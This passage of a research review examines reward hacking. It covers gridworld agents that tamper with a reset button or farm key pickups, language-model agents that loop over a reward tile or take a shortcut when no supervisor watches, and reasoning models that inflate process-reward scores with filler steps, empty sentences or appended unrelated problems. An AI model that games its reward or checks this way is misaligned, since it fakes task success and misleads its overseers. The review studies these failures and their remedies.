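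This is a borderline case of exploitation by the usual definition. The agents collected step rewards without serving the goal, but a random agent would probably have collected most of them too. It is a clear example of learner failure, because solving the task earned much more.

### A price on the reset

Metoyer then penalised the agent for each press in DoorKey, with the slower growth rate and normalisation on. At a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 runs solved the task, compared with 1 of 20 without a penalty. All 20 runs solved it at penalties of 0.1 and 1. Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1.

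The size of the rewards makes this plausible. The agents with no penalty for resets pressed about once every 16 steps. At the slower growth rate, each need grows to 0.1 in that time if nothing else relieves it, so another reset earns 3 × 0.1² = 0.03, which is more than a penalty of 0.01 but less than a penalty of 0.1.

Metoyer had expected the penalty of 0.1 to fail, predicting that only 3 of the 20 runs would solve the task. Seven of the 20 still pressed reset at least once per attempt on average, but they solved the task anyway. They learned more slowly than agents that had no reset action. Such a small penalty worked because the designer knew exactly which action to penalise. This is harder to know for a language-model agent, which can act in many more ways.

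### Farming at a loss

In DoorKey with normalisation on, some agents without the reset action failed in a different way, by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. This happened more often when needs grew faster, in none of 20 runs at a growth rate of 1/160, 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

This farming lost reward. Metoyer replayed nine farming agents trained at a growth rate of 1/20, and they averaged a return of −0.94. Their best failed attempt earned −0.54, while the best successful route earned at least 0.97 on every layout. The agents kept one need low while the other two rose almost to their maximum, which was still better than doing nothing. Without discounting, the step rewards add up to 0.75 − 3 = −2.25 if all three needs rise to 1, whereas the farmers earned between −1.54 and −1.27. An agent that had never learned to reach the goal could plausibly start farming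 because it beats doing nothing, and then get stuck farming.

Persistent farming did not appear in KeyCorridor. Agents made repeated pickups early in training, with a median peak of 28 per attempt at the fastest growth rate, but almost all later stopped, and every run solved the task. Metoyer notes that agents learned KeyCorridor quickly. Metoyer also rewarded fewer events there, only picking up a key and opening the locked door, so the two tasks differ in more than layout.

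Farming also depended on advantage normalisation. At a growth rate of 1/40, 27 of 60 DoorKey runs farmed with normalisation and none of 60 farmed without it. In a later preregistered comparison, the counts were 9 of 20 with it and none of 20 without it. But turning normalisation off does not always prevent farming. When agents received a fixed bonus for every pickup, with no ceiling, farming was worth more than reaching the goal, and all 20 runs without normalisation farmed, averaging about 297 pickups per attempt.

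Metoyer registered 23 hypotheses before the relevant runs, and 9 failed, including the predictions about the price of 0.1 and farming in KeyCorridor. Metoyer's formula for how tempting farming would be also failed. It predicted that agents would farm in at most 2 of 10 runs with a lower discount factor, but they farmed in 7. Metoyer also suspected that agents farmed because they had not yet found the goal, but starting them in the goal room early in training did not reduce farming, with 10 of 20 farming compared with 9 of 20 before.

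Three other failed predictions were that larger bonuses would increase farming, that needs which grow back would speed up learning, and that normalisation would increase repeated use of the reset. Metoyer also overestimated how many agents would partly learn the task and then lose it. In the ninth failure, the rule for detecting farmers counted agents that were merely wandering. Metoyer reproduced the collapse caused by the reset across two tasks, but could not explain the farming well enough to predict it.

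### Step rewards found by search

In the second study, Metoyer searched automatically for better step rewards. Each candidate had four needs, linked to new views, pickups, drops, and changes to doors or boxes. Twelve numbers set how much each need counted, how far an event relieved it and how fast it grew back. Metoyer tried 120 candidates chosen by CMA-ES, a search method that adapts its guesses to earlier results, and 120 drawn at random. During the search, agents trained on the tasks DoorKey and UnlockPickup. Each run's score was its average success rate over all of training, so faster learning raised the score.

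Metoyer then tested the chosen rewards on a harder version of KeyCorridor that was not used in the search. Agents with the reward chosen by CMA-ES scored 0.457, compared with 0.298 for the best reward from the random search and 0.004 for the task reward alone. The CMA-ES reward clearly helped on the new task, although only 4 of its 20 runs met the standard for solving it.

The hand-designed reward from the first study, with which all 20 runs learned this task, scored 0.768. As before, though, Metoyer had narrowed the events that earn this reward to suit KeyCorridor. On UnlockPickup, where any pickup and any change to a door or box earned the hand-designed reward, it scored 0.073, against 0.349 for the searched reward.

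In the reward that CMA-ES found, the needs for pickups, drops and door changes never grow back, so an agent earns reward only for the first of each in an attempt and can't farm them by repetition. This did not stop tampering. When Metoyer retrained agents on DoorKey with a free reset action, their score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and solved runs fell from 20 to 4. Agents with only the task reward had scored 0.286, though Metoyer measured that on different runs.

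Solving the task should still have been the better policy. The step rewards could total at most 0.64, while a median DoorKey solution earns about 0.83 from the goal alone. An agent that reset its needs at the start and then walked to the goal would have earned nearly the sum of the two. As in the first study, the agents' choices remained fairly random. Late in training, they pressed the reset on 7.9% of steps, less often than a uniformly random agent would.

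Metoyer had predicted this collapse before running the test. The search could not have avoided it, because the environments where Metoyer compared the candidates had no reset. Metoyer recommends that those environments include exploits designers can anticipate, though this would not help with exploits nobody has thought of.

Metoyer recorded the second study's plan in a public repository before the search began, but for the first study, only Metoyer's own account shows when the predictions were written. Both studies also call for caution because a single author ran them, always with PPO and on small grid worlds. Metoyer made the exploit one of seven ordinary actions, available at every step, so even a random agent used it often. An agent would not stumble on the reward this way if tampering required a long and unlikely series of actions. Metoyer also never varied the PPO setting that encourages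 random behaviour, which could matter a great deal because the failing policies were nearly random.

### The noisy television

An older experiment, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), also gave agents a button that produced reward. The agents were rewarded for curiosity, measured by how badly a learned model predicted the result of each action. As the model improves, the agent earns less in familiar places and has a reason to go elsewhere. In a maze of nine rooms, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. With the curiosity reward added, they usually learned to reach it every time.

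Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The model cannot predict the next picture, so changing the channel keeps earning reward. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

Curiosity rewards have no ceiling like the one in Metoyer's studies, so an agent could earn more by watching television than by reaching the goal, depending on the length of the attempt and the size of the rewards. Burda and colleagues did not calculate which behaviour earned more. Their result could have occurred because watching television earned more, because the agent failed to learn the behaviour that earned more, or partly for both reasons.

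Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still describe robust exploration around such distractions as an open problem. They reward improvement in the model's predictions instead of prediction errors, so random noise earns nothing on average because the model doesn't get better at predicting it. In their tests, agents explored more of a noisy maze and scored higher in Atari video games than with earlier methods. This corrects a reward given for the wrong thing. Under Metoyer's reward, solving the task was already the best policy, so the remedy there had to help the learner find it.

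### Language models that walk into the water

The closest parallel to Metoyer's result in language models is in Çağatan and Zhao's *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026). They converted a set of small test worlds into text and used GRPO to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to move around in them. Leike, Martic and colleagues had designed these worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) with two scores: the reward the agent receives and a hidden measure of whether it behaves as intended. The two scores match in some worlds and differ in others.

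In Boat Race, a grid version of CoastRunners, the agent earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 each step. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth over one arrow, earning about 22 per attempt while making almost no progress round the track. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that PPO agents trained on this reward alone also find the exploit by themselves.

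Completing laps, which Çağatan and Zhao call the best policy, is best only by the hidden score. Leike and colleagues point out that stepping back and forth earns the same reward as sailing round. Consistent with this, a larger model that completed laps without any training earned about 24, hardly more than the exploit. The reward gives the agent almost no reason to prefer laps, so this is mainly a fault in the reward.

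In another environment, Absent Supervisor, the agent loses 30 points of reward for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more than the intended route, so here too the reward is wrong.

Island Navigation matches Metoyer's result much better. The agent loses 1 point on every step and earns 50 for reaching the goal, and walking into the water ends the attempt. The reward and the hidden score are the same, yet most of the trained models learned to head for the water. Çağatan and Zhao think the models mistook water for the goal, because both end the attempt, and that GRPO then reinforced the mistake.

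GRPO compares the rewards of attempts within a group. Suppose three of four attempts enter the water after 4 steps and the other wanders until the 50-step limit, giving rewards of −4, −4, −4 and −50. The three that enter the water each receive an advantage of about +0.6 and the wanderer about −1.7, so the model becomes more likely to walk into the water. An attempt that reached the goal would earn about 45 and receive the largest advantage, but none of the four did. Like Metoyer's farmers, the model learns to prefer the less bad of two behaviours and never learns the good one.

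The step penalty contributes to the problem. Without it, wandering and drowning would both earn 0, and this group would teach the model nothing.

More capable models may be less prone to this failure. One of the three runs with the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal and scored about 45. Four larger models scored between 44 and 46 without any training on the task. But those models could already read the grid well enough to find the goal, so their success doesn't show that a better training algorithm would have enabled the smaller ones to reach it.

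Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, including GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that compares individual actions taken from the same state, so that a useful step can receive credit even in a bad attempt. GiGPO changed nothing in Island Navigation or Absent Supervisor. In Absent Supervisor, prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it, and showing the model more of its past moves had no effect.

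They also rewarded the models for more varied output. A small bonus didn't fix the failures, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent. Metoyer's failing agents suggest why more randomness is not enough by itself. These agents tried a wide range of actions and nearly all reached the goal at some point, but they didn't learn from it. In Island Navigation, most of the language models settled on going into the water before they had found the goal, so there were no successful attempts in which to give individual steps finer credit.

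## What goes wrong when the scores of reasoning steps are added up?

If a PRM scores every step of a language model's solution to a mathematics problem and the trainer adds up the scores, the model can raise its total by writing more steps. An agent in DoorKey can do much the same by picking up the key again. The model can do this even when the PRM scores every step correctly, because a true step may add nothing to the solution.

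### How the rule changes the ranking

Suppose a model solves a problem in three sound steps, each scored 0.9. In another attempt, it writes ten trivial but correct steps, each scored 0.8. How the step scores are combined determines which attempt training favours.

| Aggregation rule | Three sound steps at 0.9 | Ten trivial steps at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.8 |
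| Product | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Last score | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Only the sum favors the trivial steps, but the other rules have weaknesses too. An average rewards padding whenever a solution contains a mistake. If one of four steps is wrong, 75% of the steps are correct. If the model splits the three correct steps into nineteen, 95% are correct, although the mistake is still there.

An extra step cannot raise the minimum or the product, so neither rule rewards padding. But a plan made of three safe steps that never reaches an answer can still score higher than a full solution with one difficult step, because neither rule gives credit for finishing. Using only the last step's score relies on the PRM to account for earlier mistakes when it scores that step.

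Researchers have also used these rules to choose among finished answers. A model writes several solutions, and a program keeps the one with the best score. *SPARE* (2025) describes the minimum and the product as the common choices but reports better results with the last score. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, also found the last score slightly better than the product. Choosing among answers is less risky than training, because a flaw in the rule matters only if one of the model's ordinary attempts happens to score well because of it, whereas training changes what the model writes.

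### Filler steps

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with PPO. The reward was 5 for a correct final answer plus the PRM score of each step. Six filler steps that each scored 0.9 would therefore earn 5.4, more than a correct answer.

Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. Training with the outcome reward alone raised this to 30.6%. With the PRM scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and it fell further in later passes. The model wrote more and more short steps, and eventually some consisted of a single word or an emoji.

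In one example, a model was asked for the tenth term of a number sequence. It wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve" without doing either, and the PRM scored these two at 0.98 and 0.93. It kept adding steps until its return reached 146.42. The high scores for empty steps were PRM errors, but low scores also raised the return. Some of the later nonsense steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20, and they still increased the return because their scores were above zero.

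Gao and colleagues also tested two common remedies, subtracting a fixed penalty for each step and dividing the scores by the number of steps. They padded a correct solution with phrases such as "Step done", with copies of a middle step, or with copies of the last sentence. Under the penalty, solutions padded in the first two ways still scored far higher than the original. With enough copies of the last sentence, the padded solution scored higher than the original under both remedies.

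### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues then proposed two remedies that limit how much a solution can earn from its steps. Let r_k be the PRM's score for step k of a solution with K steps. Their Clip rule replaces this score with

min(r_k − η, 0)

where η (eta) is a threshold that the trainer chooses. If η is 0.8, a step scored 0.8 or more earns nothing and a step scored 0.3 loses 0.5. Extra steps can therefore only leave the total unchanged or lower it.

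Their Delta rule subtracts the next step's score from each step's score:

- r_k − r_{k+1} for every step before the last two
- r_{K−1} for the second-to-last step
- 0 for the last step, which the outcome reward covers

Suppose four steps have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Under Delta they earn 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0, for a total of 0.9. If the model inserts a filler step scored 0.8 before the last one, the rewards become 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.8 and 0, and the total is still 0.9. The scores between the first and last steps cancel, as in potential-based shaping, leaving only the first step's score. Since a PRM score is at most 1, a solution of any length can earn at most 1 from these rewards.

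This limit applies to the whole attempt, but PPO credits each step only with the rewards from that step onwards, which under Delta add up to r_k for step k. The last step earns nothing from the PRM, so a model about to finish can gain a little credit by writing another well-scored step first. The extra step lowers the reward of the step before it, but the model has already written that one. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive, because a good step then scores 0.

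Clip alone reached 30.3% on MATH, Delta alone 30.7%, and the two together 31.4%. All three prevented the collapse, but none scored much above the 30.6% from the outcome reward alone. Gao and colleagues also tried the combination on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Compared with outcome-only training, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points when the models always chose their most likely next token, and rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points when they sampled their answers at random.

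*Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) proposes a related method that takes the difference in the opposite direction. The method rewards a step that raises an estimate of progress and penalises one that lowers it. Once the estimate levels off, later steps receive less credit for the final result, which discourages the model from repeatedly checking a finished solution.

### Replacing the sum with the minimum

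Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that summation is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, repeats this diagnosis. Cheng and colleagues noted that people who use PRMs to choose among finished answers typically judge each answer by its worst step. They concluded that training should have the same objective:

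maximize the expected value of min(r₁, …, r_n)

Under this objective, the worst step, w, sets the value of the whole solution. The steps before w share responsibility because they led the model to it, while the steps after w make no difference. The return from step t onwards is therefore

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Ordinary training software adds rewards up, so Cheng and colleagues reweight the scores to make their sum close to the minimum:

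r_i* = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

The smaller the constant T, the more weight goes to the lowest score. With T = 0.1, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 become about 0.001, 0.199 and 0.002, which sum to 0.202. Cheng and colleagues call the method PURE.

A nine-step attempt from a real training run illustrates the difference. The model planned its approach in the first three steps and tried to solve the problem in the other six, four of which got negative scores from the PRM. When each step's value was the sum of its own score and all later scores, the planning steps got 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every solving step got a negative value. Training on those values encourages the model to plan and discourages it from solving. The reweighted scores gave all nine steps negative values, with the lowest at the first mistake.

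Cheng and colleagues tested PURE on three base models, using about 8,000 problems from MATH. They trained each model with PRM scores alone, with an exact check of the final answer alone, or with both. When they used both, only a tenth of the problems had answers to check. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Base model | Before training | PRM scores only | Answer check only | PRM scores and 10% answer checks |
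|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Models trained with PRM scores took about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy as those trained with answer checks alone. The combined version did best on all three models, but its lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from one test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two versions each scored 60%. All three versions averaged between 45% and 46% on the other four tests. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each model, so they don't reflect any later collapse.

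With ordinary summation, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, with or without the answer checks. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, well below the model's 39.5% before this training. Under the minimum rule, both versions were stable for more than 200 steps. The version that used only PRM scores failed at step 270, when its PRM reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The version with 10% answer checks remained stable.

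### Splitting and merging steps

A model can also exploit how a trainer divides the model's text into steps. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used a PRM that writes an assessment of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. The paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on four reward variants and found three exploits.

| Reward variant | Exploit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the whole solution, with no format rules | The model appended an easy problem and solved that | Exactly one answer, with nothing after it |
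| 60% verdict, 40% share of correct steps | The model split simple operations into many steps | None reported |
| Verdict, applied only to steps whose own score agrees with it | The number of steps kept growing | A penalty on the number of steps |
| 80% verdict, 20% step scores divided by the number of steps | The model put the whole solution in one step | A penalty on the number of steps |

Rahman and colleagues don't give a formula for the step penalty, so it is hard to judge how strong the penalty must be. Step scores were still useful once the model could no longer gain from adding steps. The reward in the third row gave the best average accuracy on three tests, 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone.

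When the share of correct steps counted for 40% of the reward, the model solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. Both solutions reached the right answer, but the longer one spread simple conversions over several lines. If a failed solution contains one wrong step, going from 19 to 39 steps raises its reward only from 0.379 to 0.390. But GRPO magnifies such small differences because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt in a group fails, and half get a reward of 0.379 and half get 0.390, their advantages are −1 and +1.

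The incentive to merge steps comes from the baseline, which is the average step reward that the trainer subtracts from each step's reward. In the fourth variant, each correct step in a solution with K steps earns 1/K, so a fully correct solution earns 1 before the subtraction, however the model divides it. If the average is 0.2, a correct ten-step solution ends up with 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1, a five-step solution with 0, and a one-step solution with 0.8, before any rescaling, so the model does best by putting everything in one step.

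Cheng and colleagues had the same problem under the minimum rule when they subtracted a baseline for every step. Their software started a new step at each blank line, so the model stopped writing blank lines and produced long solutions that counted as a single step. They fixed this by calculating the baseline for each token, so the number of steps no longer mattered.

Even without deliberate splitting or merging, the choice of step boundaries can decide whether training works. *PRPO* (2026), which combines step scores with outcome rewards, reports 64.4% accuracy on MATH when it places boundaries according to the model's uncertainty, 29.8% with segments of equal length, and 2.4% with random boundaries. Ordinary GRPO reached 61.2%. *PRPO* also reports that using the average step score as the outcome reward usually does worse than ordinary GRPO on AIME, a set of hard competition problems.

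### Is summation the main cause?

The best evidence for Cheng and colleagues' claim is that training collapsed at step 25 with the sum but continued well past step 200 with the minimum, using the same base model and PRM. But switching to the minimum both made the score depend on the worst reasoning step and stopped the total from growing with the number of reasoning steps.

Their own tests of the constant T suggest that the second change may matter a great deal. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 230 steps with both kinds of reward. Average accuracy was 45.6% with T = 0.1, but 42.8% both with T = 0.01, which gives almost exactly the minimum, and with T = 1, which gives something closer to an average. With T = 1, the scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 combine to 0.53, while their average is 0.63 and their minimum is 0.2. All three settings beat the untrained model's 38.6%, so the rule was useful even when it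 didn't follow the minimum closely.

Adding up step scores can also work if extra steps can't raise the total. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a scorer to estimate h_t, the probability that the reasoning first goes wrong at step t, given that all earlier steps were right. The reward for each step is log(1 − h_t), which is never positive. The sum of these rewards is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is right. Three steps with a 10% risk each total −0.32, and ten steps with a 20% risk each total −2.23, so the shorter solution scores higher.

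Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on this sum without checking any final answers, and training remained stable. With an ordinary PRM, and with another scorer that ranks neighbouring steps, rewards rose while accuracy fell and the model's output became long and repetitive. Their method averaged 48.5% across six tests, compared with 42.2% for PURE without answer checks. Training on a sum of step rewards therefore need not collapse, but they also trained their scorer differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward formula.

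Several failures remain under the minimum rule. Besides the merging of steps, Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that used PRM scores alone, and it eventually led to irrelevant or empty answers. The minimum rule offers little protection against such answers because they have no real steps to score badly. Cheng and colleagues call this failure inevitable with current PRMs and recommend adding some answer checks.

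Adding an answer check to the PRM scores did not always prevent collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM scores in a run that used both, training Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 365. Just before that, the model had begun to write long, repetitive solutions, which the exact answer check still accepted and rewarded. Cheng and colleagues blame these solutions for the collapse. They tried giving them no outcome reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which their repetition detector missed.

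Gadetsky and colleagues later used PURE's code and minimum rule with other PRMs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 training steps with a PRM trained on human step labels. With a PRM trained on the same solutions without the labels, the model completed training and showed no signs of reward hacking. The aggregation rule was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the PRM. Adding answer checks for 10% of the problems did not reliably prevent hacking with the PRM trained on human labels.

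In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to get a perfect score by appending an unrelated problem and solving it, even though the scorer judged the text as a whole and no step scores were added up. For example, after getting a question about walking speed wrong, the model multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 and received the full reward. Models trained with a scorer that judged only the final answer learned the same exploit, but later, after about 400 training steps.

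Summation therefore explains why models pad their solutions when most steps earn positive rewards, but not the other failures. The minimum rule also has a drawback, because a single misjudged step can determine the value of a whole solution. If a PRM wrongly gives a sound step a low score 5% of the time, independently for each step, about 40% of correct ten-step solutions will contain at least one such score. *VeriGate* argues against combining all the scores into one number for this reason, and instead credits each step with the sum of the scores that follow, so that individual errors matter less. But *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that existing PRMs tend to err in the other direction, marking too many steps as correct. Errors that usually go the same way do not average out when more scores are added, and the paper warns that they can accumulate over long solutions.

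## Can a trained judge of reasoning steps withstand being optimised against?

The step scores can be wrong, whatever rule combines them. A PRM learns what good steps look like from a fixed collection of solutions, and researchers usually measure its accuracy on similar ones. Reinforcement learning then makes solutions that the PRM overrates more common, and the policy drifts towards text unlike the PRM's training data, where the scores are even less reliable.

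In GRPO, a rare scoring error can have a large effect. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and the PRM gives 15 of them a score of 0.5 but mistakenly gives an empty one 0.95. The empty attempt gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others gets about −0.26, so training most encourages the one attempt the PRM misjudged.

Researchers call the result over-optimisation. The standard account is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reward models that score whole answers. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that optimising a learned reward eventually worsens performance on the true objective, and that a larger reward model delays this but does not prevent it. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports the same pattern for a model that scores individual steps,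 whose rating of an agent kept rising after the agent's success rate had peaked.

A PRM's accuracy on a test set is therefore a poor guide to how it will hold up in training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that many scorers become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format changes. In *VeriGate*, for example, PRM scores separated right from wrong solutions reasonably well on MATH problems, but much less well on two harder sets, where many correct solutions scored low. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* recommends judging PRMs by their effect on the policies they train.

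### What moves the scores

Tiwari and colleagues examined two families of process reward model (PRM). The Skywork scorers estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so they used the score after the last step. The Qwen scorer looks for the first wrong step, so they used the lowest step score. The researchers had another language model edit thousands of solutions or their questions, and measured the average change in the scores of the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs.

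| Change | Qwen scorer | Skywork scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Order changed within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced by an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
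| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The first four changes leave the reasoning intact, and the scores barely moved. The other changes should usually lower the score a lot, but often they did not. The averages also obscure how often the score failed to drop. Adding a false assumption lowered the Qwen score by the full 1 for some solutions but hardly at all for many others.

The paper's averages conflict with its text on solutions paired with unrelated questions. According to the text, the Skywork scorer reliably penalised the mismatch and the Qwen scorer mostly missed it, but the Qwen score fell further on average. Some of the other edits are also imperfect tests. One example added the assumption that two numbers were greater than 20, which doesn't necessarily make the rest of the solution wrong. A scorer can also check much of the arithmetic without seeing the question.

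The PRMs that Tiwari and colleagues tested do some real checking, but with large gaps. When only the numbers in the question were changed, the solution remained just as fluent, yet the Qwen score fell by 0.85. This suggests that the paper goes too far in concluding that current PRMs are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". Still, a policy can exploit a PRM if it finds even one gap during training.

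Tiwari and colleagues also measured how far optimised text could raise the scores of flawed solutions to AIME problems. With 100 tokens of this text, the average score from the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model rose from 0.305 to 0.924. The average from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the average from the Qwen scorer fell from 0.287 to 0.245. The researchers attribute this resistance to the larger Skywork model's size and the Qwen scorer's use of the minimum. The test covered only eight solutions and did not isolate the effect of either factor.

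### Training on the scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using PRM scores as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork scorer, the model wrote elaborate but wrong solutions, and its average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%.

With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The model stopped attempting the problems and always wrote "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mistake, so the lowest step score was perfect. Cheng and colleagues had also seen empty answers under the minimum rule.

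The Qwen scorer had resisted optimised text better than either Skywork scorer, but it failed faster in training. This is probably because the optimised text left the wrong steps in place, and under the minimum rule a wrong step keeps the score low whatever else the solution contains, whereas a policy in training can leave out the risky steps. Since 1.0 is the highest possible reward, a correct solution could at most have tied with the empty sentence, so the fault was in the reward rather than the learner.

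Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, keeping the mathematics the same, to find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style.

| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording then lowered it by 0.169, to 0.472, removing about 43% of the gain, which the researchers attribute to style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but this does not mean the mathematics improved, because the model still solved almost none of its training problems.

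In the earlier test, rewording lowered Skywork scores by only 0.02 on average. A scorer may therefore be insensitive to style in ordinary solutions and still reward the particular style that a model learns in training. The two figures are not fully comparable because the earlier test used the larger Skywork scorer. The experiment also did not reword the untrained model's solutions, which would have shown how much rewording alone lowers the smaller scorer's ratings.

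This test was severe because a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hardly solve any AIME problems, so it had little chance of raising its reward by reasoning better. Its accuracy also had almost no room to fall, so the experiment could not show how much PRM training damages a capable model. With a larger model and easier problems, Cheng and colleagues had found that PRM scores alone raised accuracy before training failed.

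The missing outcome reward matters too, but adding one might not have helped much on these problems. If 4% of a model's attempts are correct, at least 72% of groups of eight attempts will contain no correct answer. Every attempt in such a group gets the same outcome reward, so the PRM scores alone determine which ones training favours.

### When good steps outweigh a wrong answer

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, looked for incentives to exploit step rewards in the existing VersaPRM dataset. It contains about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. Each step is labelled 1 if it is good and −1 if it is poor. The researchers added up each solution's labels, added 1 for a correct final answer, and checked which solution to each question earned the most.

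Under this reward, a correct solution with four good steps earns 5, but a wrong solution with seven good steps and one poor step earns 6. A model would therefore get more reward for writing the longer, wrong solution.

| Reward | Correct, highest reward | Correct, lower reward | Wrong, highest reward | Wrong, lower reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of labels plus outcome | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
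| Delta rule plus outcome | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| Either of the two corrections by Forbes and colleagues | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

About 30% of the solutions that earned the highest reward for their question were wrong. These made up only 3.2% of all solutions because few solutions earned the highest reward. Some of them may belong to questions that none of the recorded solutions answered correctly. Many of the correct solutions with a lower reward were probably outscored only by a longer correct one, which would encourage padding but not wrong answers.

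The simpler of the two corrections subtracts the solution's average step reward from each step's reward. If four steps earn 1 and one earns −1, the average is 0.6, so the good steps now earn 0.4 each and the poor one −1.6. These adjusted rewards always sum to zero, so only the outcome affects a solution's total. A one-sentence answer like the one in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment would earn nothing from its single step.

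The zeros in the table's last row therefore follow from the correction's arithmetic. Forbes and colleagues did not train a model in this study, so it shows that the incentive exists, but not whether a model would learn to follow it or how well a model would learn from the corrected rewards. If all the steps in a solution have the same label, for example, the correction removes the step signal entirely.

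### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is often cited for the view that PRMs don't work in large-scale training. It describes how DeepSeek trained reasoning models with GRPO and lists PRMs among the company's unsuccessful attempts.

The paper gives three reasons. First, a step in general reasoning is hard to define. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek found that the benefits were limited compared with the extra computation.

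DeepSeek supports the word "inevitably" by citing Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who studied models that score whole answers, and the passage gives no measurements from a run with a PRM. DeepSeek is also more cautious elsewhere in the paper than that word suggests, accepting that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and warning readers not to conclude from its failures that the approach cannot work.

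For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for both outcomes and steps because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. It did use learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, but in the second round of reinforcement learning it limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps, since longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this was feasible only because earlier stages had established the model's reasoning ability.

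### Updating the scorer during training

If a PRM fails because the policy has moved away from the PRM's training data, one remedy is to keep retraining the PRM on the policy's latest attempts. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) proposed one such method, PRIME, in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. PRIME needs only a right-or-wrong label for each final answer, which avoids the labelling problem that DeepSeek described.

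PRIME builds on an idea from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The scorer is itself a language model, and the reward for a step compares the probability that it gives the step with the probability from a fixed reference model:

step reward = β log(scorer's probability / reference model's probability)

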